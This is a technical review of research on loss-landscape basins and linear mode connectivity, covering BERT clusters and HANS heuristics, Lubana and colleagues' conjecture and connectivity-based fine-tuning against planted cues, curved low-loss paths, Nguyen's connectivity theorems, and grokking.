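Among the MNLI networks, the 12 in the smaller cluster nearly always accept a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words, and even the best of them scored only about 16% on the lexical overlap examples. The larger cluster does better on these but tends to do worse on the constituent examples. Juneja and colleagues take that weakness as a sign of some grasp of grammar, since a network must recognize complete phrases to favor them. They describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

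These labels are only approximate. The larger cluster's 30% is well below guessing, so its networks don't interpret the sentences correctly either. A network that only compared sets of words would also fail the constituent examples, because their premises contain every word of the hypothesis too. The "bag of words" description therefore leaves out whatever makes the smaller cluster relatively successful on them.

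The other two tasks add less evidence. On PAWS-QQP the clusters differ by only 0.012. On CoLA the smaller cluster is a single network out of 48. It did better than the others on unfamiliar sentences, but one network isn't enough to show that the members of a basin share a strategy.

### How strong the link is

Juneja and colleagues correlated each MNLI network's position relative to the two clusters with its score on the lexical overlap examples. When they used the convexity gap to measure position, the correlation had an absolute value of 0.65 with 256 examples per mixture and was stronger with 512. When they used the ordinary barrier instead, the absolute value was 0.49. Squaring 0.65 and 0.49 shows that a straight-line fit accounts for about 42% and 24% of the variation in HANS scores, respectively.

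Knowing only a network's cluster is less informative. The HANS scores have a standard deviation of 11.0 percentage points within the larger cluster and 3.3 within the smaller one. Given these figures and the averages in the table, cluster membership accounts for roughly 30% of the variance, so most of the spread that McCoy and colleagues found is among networks in the same cluster.

A skeptic could also argue that the smaller cluster just contains worse networks. The clusters' averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart on ordinary MNLI examples, compared with 1.9 on HANS. Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters overlap less on HANS, where all 12 networks in the smaller cluster fall at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average, compared with 1.0 on MNLI. They add that networks that do well on the constituent examples tend to do worse on MNLI, which a difference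 in general quality wouldn't explain. I find the second reply more convincing, because 1.3 and 1.0 aren't far apart. For QQP, they concede that ordinary performance matches the clusters better than performance on PAWS-QQP does, and that the rearranged questions in PAWS-QQP may not capture what separates the clusters.

Differences in unit order probably don't explain the barriers. All the networks started from the same BERT weights, and when Juneja and colleagues ran Git Re-Basin's matching within each attention head, the best ordering it found was the one already in place. The search may have missed a better ordering.

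The optimizer may have made the barriers larger. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) reports that networks with no nonlinear units stayed connected under SGD even with eight layers, while Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, quickly produced barriers between shallower ones. The BERT networks were trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, so the same networks trained with another optimizer might show smaller barriers, though this wouldn't explain why the barriers line up with HANS scores.

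Clustering networks by the straight-line distance between their weights works about as well as clustering them by the convexity gap. When Juneja and colleagues tried it, the clusters were very clear and predicted HANS scores well. So distance could be what predicts the scores, with the barrier as a by-product. They answer that the barrier grows with distance at different rates within and between clusters, which suggests that the barrier depends on more than distance.

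Two further experiments limit how far the result extends. In the first, training the classifying layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduced the convexity gaps and removed the strong clustering, but the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly. The second used RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but had longer pretraining. The RoBERTa networks did much better on the lexical overlap examples. They had barriers about as large as BERT's but formed no clear clusters. So networks can still vary on HANS when the clusters disappear, and large barriers can exist between networks that do not fall into groups with recognizable strategies.

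### Differences inside the BERT networks

HANS scores measure only a network's outputs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal representations of the same MNLI networks, taking the ten best and ten worst on the lexical overlap examples. It uses stitching, which runs an input through the early layers of one network and passes the result to the later layers of another. If the combination still works, the two networks represent the input in compatible ways at the point where they join.

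Joining two networks at an early layer barely reduced accuracy, whichever group they came from. When the first network supplied more than three quarters of the layers, joining a good network to a bad one caused a large drop in accuracy, while joining two from the same group still caused almost none. A statistical comparison of the networks' internal activations also separated the groups only in the later layers. Both methods used ordinary MNLI sentences.

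This is good evidence that the two groups differ in their internal processing, and that the difference is near the end of the network. It's weaker evidence about barriers, because Brown and colleagues chose their groups by HANS score and didn't try to recover the clusters. They left out the 80 networks with scores in between, where basin and behavior match least closely.

### Planted cues in images

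The features that separate the text clusters are a matter of interpretation. Lubana and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planting the features themselves.

Two networks are mechanistically similar, in their sense, if they are invariant to the same attributes of the input. To state invariance exactly, let $D$ be a dataset and $D_{i\to\alpha}$ the same dataset with attribute $i$ set to the value $\alpha$ in every example. A network with weights $\theta$ is invariant to attribute $i$ if

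$$L(D;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, L(D_{i\to\alpha};\theta).$$

Testing attributes one at a time is enough, because a network that ignores each of two attributes also ignores changes to both.

This definition is all-or-nothing. A network that relies mostly on shape and a little on background counts as similar to one that does the reverse, because neither is invariant to either attribute. Yet the two would often disagree about a boat on a road. Trained networks also rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so in their experiments Lubana and colleagues rely on comparisons of accuracy on altered images.

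They built three datasets in which an easy cue gives away the label:

- CIFAR-10 images with a small box, three pixels by three, whose position depends on the class.
- CIFAR-100 images with a similar box, whose color gives the first digit of the class number and whose position gives the second.
- "Dominoes", which join a CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from the matching class of another dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

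Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that works, so those trained on enough images with a cue come to depend on it. Testing them on four versions of the images measures this dependence: with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the original cue but a random image. On the last version, a network that uses only the cue does well, while one that uses only the picture does no better than chance.

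Lubana and colleagues found a loss barrier on the straight line between networks trained with cues and networks trained without them, even after activation matching, though curved low-loss paths connected the two. They then conjectured that if two minima on a dataset can't be linearly connected, up to symmetries of the architecture, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar (Conjecture 1).

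### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

They tested the conjecture by training VGG-13 and ResNet-18 image networks on data with cues, then fine-tuning them for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on images without cues. They compared each network before and after fine-tuning. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the cue. A large rate produced a barrier between the two, and the network stopped relying on the cue.

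The exception was a network whose original training images all carried a cue. For this network, even a small learning rate led to a barrier and a change in behavior. Lubana and colleagues explain that it had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so it had no other mechanism to use and had to learn one.

These results suggest that gentle fine-tuning on a little clean data may not remove a network's reliance on the cue. The network can score well on clean images afterward and still follow the cue as soon as it reappears.

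However, the experiment is a fairly weak test of Conjecture 1. The conjecture would fail if two networks had a barrier between them but the same invariances. Fine-tuning a cue-dependent network on clean images is unlikely to produce such a pair, because any change large enough to raise a barrier is also likely to weaken the dependence on the cue. A harder test is to train several networks from different seeds on the same data, so that they should learn the same features, and check for barriers that remain after alignment. Lubana and colleagues ran a version of this test on artificial data, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. Two networks that had learned the same complicated attribute became linearly connected after their hidden units were reordered, as the conjecture predicts.

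The same test is much harder to interpret for large networks. Barriers remained between the transformers that Tran and colleagues retrained on ImageNet, even after an extensive search for a good alignment. Either those networks differ in their invariances, or the search missed a good alignment, or Conjecture 1 is false. Without a way to certify that an alignment is the best one, one can always defend the conjecture by attributing the barriers to a failed search.

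### Fine-tuning that forces a barrier

If barriers go with changes of mechanism, then forcing a barrier might force a change. This is the idea behind connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It starts from a network $\theta_C$ that depends on a cue, and trains new weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + L_B + \tfrac1K L_I,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on images without the cue. The barrier term is

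$$L_B = \mathbb{E}_t\,\Big|\,1 - L_{\text{cue}}\big((1-t)\theta + t\theta_C\big)\Big| ,$$

where $L_{\text{cue}}$ is the loss on images with the cue and $t$ is a random number, usually near one half. This term is smallest when mixtures of the new and old networks have a loss of 1, so it pushes up a barrier between them. The target of 1 keeps the loss from growing without limit. The invariance term $L_I$ takes the network's average internal response to each class, at the layer before the output, and penalizes the squared difference between images with and without the cue.

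Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned with 2,500 clean images. When 60% of the original CIFAR-10 training images had carried the box, ResNet-18 reached these accuracies:

| Method | No cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

In the last column, the network still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the picture showed something unrelated. After CBFT it did so 8.75% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. CBFT lowered accuracy on images without a cue by 1.6 percentage points.

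To find out which term does the work, they removed each in turn. With 70% of training images carrying a cue, accuracy on random images was:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| Without the barrier term | 18.6% | 88.9% |
| Without the invariance term | 8.26% | 25.5% |
| Full method | 8.60% | 21.2% |

On CIFAR-10, either term removes most of the dependence on the cue. On CIFAR-100, the invariance term alone has almost no effect, and the barrier term produces nearly all of the reduction. This is probably the best experimental support for a link between barriers and mechanisms, because the experimenters imposed the barrier and the behavior then changed.

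A barrier doesn't determine which new mechanism the network will learn. On Dominoes, networks trained without the invariance term learned to use the cue as evidence against the right class instead of ignoring it. In the 70% condition, their accuracy was 74.6% with no cue and 28.2% with a correct one.

It's also a little surprising that the barrier term works. It compares the two networks without aligning them, so training could in principle satisfy it by moving the network towards a copy of the original with its units reordered, which would still follow the cue. In these experiments, training produced a new mechanism instead.

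*AI Alignment*, a broad 2023 survey, presents CBFT as a promising remedy for networks that rely on misleading features in their training data. The survey is right that CBFT changes the mechanism where ordinary fine-tuning often fails to. But CBFT needs examples with and without the misleading feature, so someone has to know what the feature is. That was easy when the feature was a planted box, but it would have been much harder with the BERT networks before HANS existed.

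### The direction of the implication

Under Conjecture 1, two networks that are not linearly connected have different mechanisms. It does not follow that linearly connected networks share a mechanism, and a model with two weights shows why.

Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and in the training data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the right answer is their common value. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss. Every mixture $(1-t,\,t)$ also has zero loss because its weights add up to 1, so there is no barrier between the two solutions. Yet the first model ignores $x_2$ and the second ignores $x_1$, so they give different answers whenever the two inputs differ.

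Lubana and colleagues recognize this, writing that their claims don't rule out linear connections between dissimilar networks and giving linear models as a case. They are less careful elsewhere. Captions in their appendix describe linearly connected networks as mechanistically similar, and in their summary table they treat the exceptions as mainly theoretical because gradient descent tends to learn all the features that predict the label when those features are equally simple. In the example, training would end at (½, ½) from zero weights but not from other starting weights.

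*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) also warns, based on experiments with simple networks, that two networks may have reached different minima even when there appears to be no barrier between them. If overfitting has already raised the test loss at both endpoints, the test loss between them can look flat even where the training loss shows a barrier.

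Other papers have described the conjecture as settled. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Lubana and colleagues with a proof of it, and *AI Alignment* calls it demonstrated. What they have is a theorem about a simplified network with one hidden layer, whose output is the average of its ReLU units. The argument goes as follows:

1. If two such networks have zero loss and every mixture of them does too, then matching units must switch on for exactly the same inputs.
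2. Units that detect a simple attribute switch on for a different share of inputs than units that detect a complicated one.
3. So if two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering can match their units, and they can't be linearly connected.

Under the theorem, different mechanisms therefore imply a barrier. Lubana and colleagues present this as verifying Conjecture 1 in the simplified setting, but it is a version of the converse, since the conjecture is that a barrier implies different mechanisms. To prove the conjecture itself, they would have to show that networks with the same invariances can always have their units matched.

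That step can fail. Suppose a network of almost the same kind has one input and three ReLU units whose outputs it adds up, and its task is to return $2|x|$. The incoming weights (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2) both solve the task exactly, because in each case the positive weights add up to 2 and the negative ones to −2. The two networks agree on every input, so they are mechanistically similar. But one has a single positive weight and the other has two, so any ordering of the units pairs at least one positive weight with a negative one. The best ordering gives the midpoint (1.5, 0, −1.5), which returns $1.5|x|$ instead of $2|x|$, so a barrier remains.

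Gradient descent can produce both networks, so nobody has to set their weights by hand. With small steps, it reaches the first network from starting weights of (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and the second from (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), because the positive weights all receive the same updates as each other, and so do the negative weights.

The example refutes Conjecture 1 for very narrow networks if reordering units is the only symmetry allowed. If splitting and merging units are also allowed, as in Theus and colleagues' list, one network can be turned into the other, and the example no longer refutes the conjecture. In a wide network, about half the weights would start out positive in every run, so the mismatch would be proportionally small. Like the view that minima are copies of one solution, Conjecture 1 is more plausible for wide networks and depends on how many symmetries one allows.

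### Same behavior, different algorithm

The conjecture is less useful for detecting different algorithms than its wording suggests. "No linear connection implies dissimilar mechanisms" is logically equivalent to "similar mechanisms imply a linear connection", up to symmetries. The definition of similarity depends only on how the loss responds to changes in the input, so two networks that are correct on every input count as similar however they compute their answers. The conjecture therefore implies that, up to symmetries, they are linearly connected even if they use different algorithms.

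Suppose two networks add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one step by step and the other by the formula $n(n+1)/2$. If both are always right, Conjecture 1 predicts that some symmetry removes the barrier between them. Either the conjecture is false, or these two different algorithms have no barrier between them once that symmetry is applied. In both cases, Conjecture 1 doesn't support the idea that a barrier indicates a different algorithm in the ordinary sense, only the narrower idea that it indicates a difference in which features the networks respond to.

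Ainsworth and colleagues' two hand-set networks are a pair of this kind, since no reordering can connect them. Lubana and colleagues restrict their claims mainly to networks that gradient descent finds, which excludes this pair. Their experiments don't show whether training produces similar pairs in larger networks, because they compare either networks that rely on the cue with networks that don't, or networks that rely on the same attribute with each other, and the latter turn out to be connected.

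## The view that basins and algorithms do not correspond

Conjecture 1 concerns straight paths between networks. If the path may curve, researchers can usually find one along which the loss stays low, even when the two networks rely on different features of the input. This is one argument that basins do not correspond to algorithms. Another is that some networks learn two algorithms at once during a single training run.

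### How to find a curve

Two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, reported curved low-loss paths in 2018. Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson, in *Visualizing Mode Connectivity*, explain how Garipov's group finds them. Let $A$ and $B$ be two trained networks and $C$ a third set of weights of the same size. Then

$$\varphi(t) = (1-t)^2A + 2t(1-t)\,C + t^2B$$

traces a smooth curve from $A$ at $t=0$ to $B$ at $t=1$. The curve bends towards $C$ without reaching it. Halfway along, the weights are $A/4 + C/2 + B/4$. $A$ and $B$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only $C$, by repeating four steps:

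1. Pick a random $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network $\varphi(t)$ on a batch of examples and measure its loss.
3. Work out how the loss would respond to each weight of $\varphi(t)$, and multiply by $2t(1-t)$, which is $C$'s share in the mixture.
4. Move $C$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

This lowers the average loss over the curve. The loss could still spike over a short stretch, so one then checks it at many points along the curve.

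On the straight line between two separately trained networks, the loss typically rises to the level of an untrained network. But it stayed effectively constant along a trained curve between two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100. A path of two straight segments that meet at $C$ worked too. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) summarizes another method, used by Draxler's group, which inserts points along the straight line and adjusts them until the path bends into a region of low loss. This worked for ResNets and DenseNets, another family of image networks. Later groups found curves between networks trained with different optimizers, batch sizes and learning rate schedules.

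Izmailov and colleagues used ensembles to test whether the networks along the curve compute different functions. The networks might all compute the same function, since rescaling the layers of a ReLU network gives a continuous family of equivalent weights. An ensemble of $A$ and the network about 30% of the way along the curve did as well as an ensemble of $A$ and $B$. An ensemble outperforms its members only when they disagree, so the networks on the curve must compute different functions from $A$, and the difference appears by the 30% point.

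The curves may provide little information about the particular networks they connect, though. In 2019, Ivan Skorokhodov and Mikhail Burtsev extended the method to search for flat slices through the landscape in which the loss forms a chosen picture. Izmailov and colleagues report that the pair found such a slice for every picture they tried. With that much freedom in the weights, it would be more surprising if two good networks had no low-loss curve between them.

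### Beyond image classifiers

The early methods failed on some pairs of networks. According to Yao and colleagues, a 2026 method by Tian and others, which moves one network towards the other layer by layer, extended the result to a wider range of image classifiers. Yao and colleagues adapted this method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

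Their procedure moves some layers part of the way to the destination, rescales them, trains the network until its loss is low again, and repeats. The rescaling is necessary because averaging two unrelated sets of weights shrinks them. If both have mean zero and variance $v$, their average has variance $v/2$. Moving all the layers at once failed, so the procedure adds them in the order that data flows through the model. Retraining also needed Adam, because SGD often couldn't bring the loss back down.

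The method found a low-loss path for each kind of model. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one pair of networks per model, and in several layers the path ended only near its destination. The path is also a rather loose connection, since the method creates it by continuing to train one network while pulling its weights towards those of another.

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether different optimizers reach separate regions of the loss landscape. AdamW tends towards solutions in which no single weight exceeds a limit. Muon, a newer optimizer, instead limits how much a whole matrix of weights can stretch its input. For two-layer ReLU networks, they prove that the zero-loss solutions within one optimizer's limit form a single connected set if the network is wide enough. In a narrow network they constructed, AdamW and Muon reached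 solutions that no zero-loss path connects.

The theorem applies only to very wide networks. For Muon, it requires four times as many units as there are patterns in which a unit can switch on and off across the training examples. With only 100 examples of ten numbers each, in general position, there are about 3.8 trillion patterns. The experiments went beyond the theorem. In small GPT-2-type language models, low-loss paths connected pairs trained with the same optimizer and pairs trained with different optimizers. Along the paths between models trained with different optimizers, the characteristic structure of the weight matrices changed smoothly from one optimizer's type to the other's.

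### A curve between two mechanisms

Unlike the researchers above, Lubana and colleagues controlled which features their networks used, by planting cues in the training data. They then applied the curve method to these networks. A curve with one trained bend connected a ResNet-18 that relied on the small box to one trained without the box, despite the barrier on the straight line between them.

The connection holds only for the kind of data used to find the curve. The networks along it can't all stay accurate on altered versions of the images, such as those with a random box, because the network at one end classifies by the box and the network at the other end ignores it. Lubana and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic connectivity" for paths along which the loss also stays low on all the altered datasets, and they found none between these networks.

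The curved low-loss path between networks with different mechanisms also implies a straight low-loss path between some pair of networks with different mechanisms. If one divides the curve into enough short pieces and replaces each with a straight segment, the loss stays about as low as before, so each network in the resulting chain is linearly connected to the next. The networks at the two ends have different invariances, so at least two neighbors in the chain must also have different invariances. The difference between those neighbors may be very slight, and ordinary training may never reach either of them.

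### Proposition 2 and its proof

Lubana and colleagues also claim that such curves must exist. Their Proposition 2 states that if a network has enough weights, a continuous low-loss path connects any two mechanistically dissimilar minima on a dataset. The proof relies mainly on *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021).

In the two-unit network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, for example, no zero-loss path, straight or curved, connects the two orderings of the units. Zero loss requires one unit with a positive incoming weight to handle positive inputs and one with a negative incoming weight to handle negative inputs. For the units to exchange roles, each incoming weight would have to pass through zero, and at that point the other unit would have to handle both kinds of input alone, which it can't.

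Adding a spare unit removes the obstacle. Suppose the incoming and outgoing weights are all 1 for unit 1, −1 for unit 2, and 0 for unit 3, the spare.

1. Raise unit 3's incoming weight to 1. Its outgoing weight is zero, so the output doesn't change.
2. Lower unit 1's outgoing weight from 1 to 0 while raising unit 3's from 0 to 1. The two units respond identically, so their total contribution stays the same, and unit 1 becomes idle.
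3. Let unit 1 take over from unit 2 in the same way, and then unit 2 from unit 3.

Units 1 and 2 have now exchanged roles, and the network computed $x$ throughout.

Şimşek and colleagues generalize this to networks with smooth units. They assume that the smallest network able to reach zero loss can do so in only one way, apart from reordering its units. If that network has one hidden layer of three units, it has six isolated zero-loss minima. Adding a fourth unit joins them into one connected set made of 60 flat pieces. In deeper networks, one extra unit per layer is enough to connect the minima.

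But every network in this connected set computes the same function, and Proposition 2 needs a path between networks that compute different functions. To get one, Lubana and colleagues use the stronger claim that all zero-loss weights lie in the connected set. Şimşek and colleagues prove this claim only for networks with one hidden layer, and only when the training data cover every possible input.

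That condition defeats the purpose, because if the data cover every input, all zero-loss networks agree everywhere and are therefore mechanistically similar. This rules out the interesting case, in which one network uses the shape of a boat and another uses the water behind it, because the data would include boats on roads. Lubana and colleagues mistakenly write that the theorem's proof doesn't depend on the distribution of the data. The claim can fail on finite data. Şimşek and colleagues themselves mention a finite dataset, constructed by Kuditipudi and others, on which a two-layer ReLU network has isolated zero-loss minima despite having more units than it needs.

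A commenter on the forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* similarly objected that assuming a single minimum up to permutation means assuming that no mechanistically distinct minima exist. The commenter then noticed that Lubana and colleagues also cite a 2019 theorem by Quynh Nguyen as a similar result, and concluded that the theorem does prove the proposition, but only for networks with a layer that has two hidden units per training example.

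### What Nguyen's theorem requires

The commenter's reading is right about the width, though there are further conditions. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, considers, for any number $\alpha$, the set of all weights whose loss is at most $\alpha$. If every such set is connected, then a path that never rises above the higher of their two losses joins any two networks. For $N$ distinct training examples and any of the usual losses, the theorem guarantees this when:

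- the first hidden layer has at least $2N$ units;
- from the second hidden layer on, each layer is narrower than the one before;
- the units use a strictly increasing rule without upper or lower limit, such as Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

With ordinary ReLU units, every hidden layer must have at least $2N$ units.

The two networks need not agree on inputs outside the training data, so Proposition 2 holds for networks this wide. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021), which the forum discussion missed, lowers the required width of the first layer from $2N$ to $N+1$, with the other conditions unchanged. The bound cannot be lowered further without new assumptions, because the set of zero-loss minima can be disconnected in a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units. The counterexamples need at least as many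 outputs as hidden units, which is unusual in practice.

The required width depends on the number of training examples, $N$, because the proof relies on redundant units in the first layer. Each unit in that layer produces a list of $N$ outputs, one per example. With more than $N$ units, at least one of these lists must be a weighted sum of the others. The other units can therefore take over that unit's contribution, and one can then change its incoming weights freely. By repeating this, one can replace the first layer of $A$ with that of $B$ one unit at a time, without changing any output on the training data. Connecting the remaining layers is then an easier problem, for which a path exists.

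However, the unit is redundant only on the training examples. On other inputs, the units that replace it may produce a different output, so the network's behavior on those inputs can change along the path even though its loss doesn't. The theorem's paths connect different mechanisms because the loss doesn't measure the difference between them.

Real networks are much narrower than this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the 2019 theorem requires 100,000 units in the first hidden layer. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so that layer alone would have about 307 million weights, while a whole ResNet-18 has about 11 million. With ReLU units, ten billion weights would connect two neighboring hidden layers. Nguyen also notes that the results don't directly apply to the convolutional networks in which Garipov's and Draxler's groups found their curves. Even so, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing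 Overparameterized Networks* (2026) calls the width requirement mild. Lubana and colleagues mention the condition on narrowing layers but not the one on width.

### A better argument for curved paths

Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, give a result that comes much closer to practice. They prove that a low-loss path connects two trained networks if half-width networks can match the loss of each. One half-width network is trained from scratch on the raw inputs. The others are trained on the outputs of half the units in one layer of the original network, and they must match its loss whichever layer is chosen. The two original networks must have the same layout, but they can compute different functions.

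They tested the condition on networks of ordinary size. It held approximately for a network with ten hidden layers of 245 units on MNIST, for one with five hidden layers of 500 units on CIFAR-10, and for a VGG-11. They also followed the path between two networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the loss along it stayed close to zero.

They also derive a condition on width from this, under further assumptions about what the hidden layers compute. The last two hidden layers need a number of units that grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, but the constant factor is large. For CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt{N}$ is about 224, the exact condition requires roughly 2,800 units in each of the two layers. In their experiments with two hidden layers, about 500 were enough.

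The path works by a handover. It clears half of the units in $A$, builds a second solution there, and moves the output from the old half to the new one. If the two halves produce $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, then during the handover the network produces

$$(1-s)f(x) + s\,g(x),$$

with $s$ rising from 0 to 1. The usual losses are convex in the output, so the loss of this mixture is at most $(1-s)L(f) + sL(g)$. Straight interpolation averages the weights of two networks, which often ruins them. The handover averages their answers, which is safe.

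Suppose $f$ recognizes boats by their shape and $g$ recognizes them by the water around them. Halfway along the path from $f$ to $g$, the network runs both detectors and averages their outputs. This requires spare capacity, but the two detectors need not have anything in common, so a curved low-loss path is almost no evidence that two networks use the same algorithm. The absence of such a path would be more informative, since it would suggest that the network has no room for a second solution.

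### Two algorithms in one descent

The handover is an artificial path, but ordinary training can also produce networks that run two algorithms at once. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, gets new examples wrong for a long time, and then learns to get them right. A typical task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network can memorize the sums in its training set or learn a method that works for all sums.

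*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against the natural explanation that the network first falls into a memorization basin, then drifts along the bottom until it happens to enter the basin of the general algorithm. The argument is based on research that Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. They worked out the general algorithm that a trained network had learned, which uses trigonometric functions, and followed its development during training. They divided training into three phases: memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

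In the post's account, the circuits for the general algorithm start to form almost as soon as training begins and develop gradually, long before they noticeably affect the network's answers. At first the gradient (the direction of steepest change in the loss, which training follows) points mostly towards memorization, but also slightly towards the general algorithm. The loss on new examples starts to change noticeably only when the general circuits are already nearly right. The network then relies on them more and more, which makes it easier for training to refine them.

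The post suggests imagining two separate basins, one for each algorithm, whose heights add up. A small example shows how this could hide progress. Let $u$ and $v$ measure how far the network is from completing each algorithm, and let the loss be

$$100u^2 + v^2,$$

starting from $u=v=1$. Suppose each step of gradient descent multiplies $u$ by 0.2, which fixes the factor for $v$ at 0.992. In ten steps the loss falls from 101 to 0.85. Almost all of this comes from $u$, which is now practically zero. But $v$ has also covered about 8% of its distance, and it continues to shrink at the same rate. Anyone who watched only the loss would see a network that quickly learned one thing and then almost stopped.

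The phases fit this picture, although their order suggests that much of the general circuit forms after the main period of memorization, so "from the start" may be a little too strong. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that the general algorithm grows while memorization still determines the output.

One commenter suggests why the general algorithm takes longer to learn. Each new entry in a table of memorized answers helps by itself, but the general algorithm works only when all its parts fit together, so a half-finished version contributes little to the output. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

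It is less certain that other networks behave this way. The post notes that the grokking network has far more weights than its task needs, while large language models have few relative to their data. Its speculation about hidden goals in large language models depends on the grokking result extending to them. The grokking evidence also comes from observations during training rather than from a comparison of separately trained networks, so it doesn't show that networks trained from different seeds would learn different algorithms.

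However, grokking provides another example for the first argument. Once the training loss is low and stays low, the rest of the training run is a low-loss path from a network that mostly memorizes to one that mostly uses the general algorithm. Gradient descent finds this path without anyone choosing its endpoint in advance.

### How much depends on the word "basin"

Another commenter on the post accepts these facts but rejects the conclusion. The commenter argues that two points share a basin only if internal symmetries of the network turn one into the other, so they must have the same intermediate representations as well as the same answers on the training data. By this definition, each new piece of circuitry puts the network in a new basin, and the network passes through dozens of basins between memorization and grokking. It is never in two at once, because a mixture of memorization and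 the general algorithm is a third algorithm with its own basin.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the different meanings of the word are separate:

| What joins the weights in a basin | Can one basin hold several algorithms? | Grokking, once the training loss is low |
|---|---|---|
| Any low-loss path | Yes | The network stays in one basin |
| Straight lines without barriers | Yes, as in the model with two weights | Depends on the barriers between stages of training |
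| Internal symmetries | No, by definition | Each new piece of circuitry means a new basin |

The strict definition makes basins correspond to algorithms, but a basin is then no longer a low region in the landscape, because two orderings of the same units would share a basin despite the large barrier between them. It is also unclear where "dozens" comes from. Exact symmetries leave the function unchanged, so any training step that alters the function at all would lead to a new basin. To count dozens rather than thousands, one has to decide which changes amount to a new piece of circuitry, and that decision comes from studying the computation, so one would have to know the algorithm before identifying its basin.

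A commenter also argued against the post that networks share a basin if and only if they generalize in similar ways, citing the papers by Juneja and colleagues and by Lubana and colleagues. Another replied that those results concern straight lines, and that Lubana and colleagues also found curves between dissimilar networks. The reply is correct, and even for straight lines "if and only if" is too strong, because Conjecture 1 covers only one direction.

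Apart from the meaning of "basin", the dispute is about whether the shape of the loss landscape predicts which algorithm a network learns. The post argues against the idea that a network settles into the algorithm with the widest basin and stays there. Grokking is evidence against this idea if "basin" means what a plot of the training loss shows, because the plot is nearly flat while the algorithm changes. The proponent of the strict definition still expects training to end in the largest basin, meaning the one with the most directions in which the weights can move without changing the algorithm. That could be true even if every basin visible in a plot contains many algorithms, but testing it requires a measure of size that doesn't depend on how the loss looks in a plot.

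## What a straight low-loss path shows about two computations

A handover path can join unrelated algorithms because it averages the networks' answers, whereas a straight path averages their weights. The network with averaged weights might work for at least two reasons, and only one of them supports the conclusion that the original networks were doing the same thing.

Both depend on what averaging does to a single layer. For a given input, let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the features of networks $A$ and $B$ at some layer, meaning the outputs of its units, and let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the weights leading to the next layer. Suppose the averaged network's features at this layer are the average of $h_A$ and $h_B$. The next layer then receives

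$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{h_A+h_B}{2} \;=\; \tfrac14\big(W_Ah_A + W_Bh_B + W_Ah_B + W_Bh_A\big).$$

The products $W_Ah_A$ and $W_Bh_B$ are what each network computes by itself. In the cross terms, $W_Ah_B$ and $W_Bh_A$, one network's weights act on the other network's features, which those weights were not trained on. The average can work if the sum of the cross terms equals the sum of the networks' own products, or if the cross terms are close to zero.

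### Features that match

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked inside networks that were already linearly connected. They found a property they call layerwise linear feature connectivity. If $f_\ell(A)$ stands for the features of network $A$ at layer $\ell$, the property is that for every layer and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f_\ell\big((1-t)A+tB\big) \;\propto\; (1-t)\,f_\ell(A) + t\,f_\ell(B).$$

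Mixing the weights of $A$ and $B$ gives the same features as mixing their features, up to a scaling factor. This is a much stronger condition than low loss, which is one number for the whole network. It also limits the mixtures' errors, because any mixture of the two networks' class scores chooses the right class wherever $A$ and $B$ both do. If each is wrong on at most 5% of images, no mixture can be wrong on more than 10%.

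To test the property, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sides of the formula for each test image, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the line. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Some pairs of networks were made by matching the units of two networks, and others by splitting one training run in two after its first few epochs. The similarity was close to 1 in nearly every layer of the networks they tested, which included VGG-16, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. The features of $A$ and $B$ were clearly less similar to each other, so the result isn't explained by the two networks having the same features.

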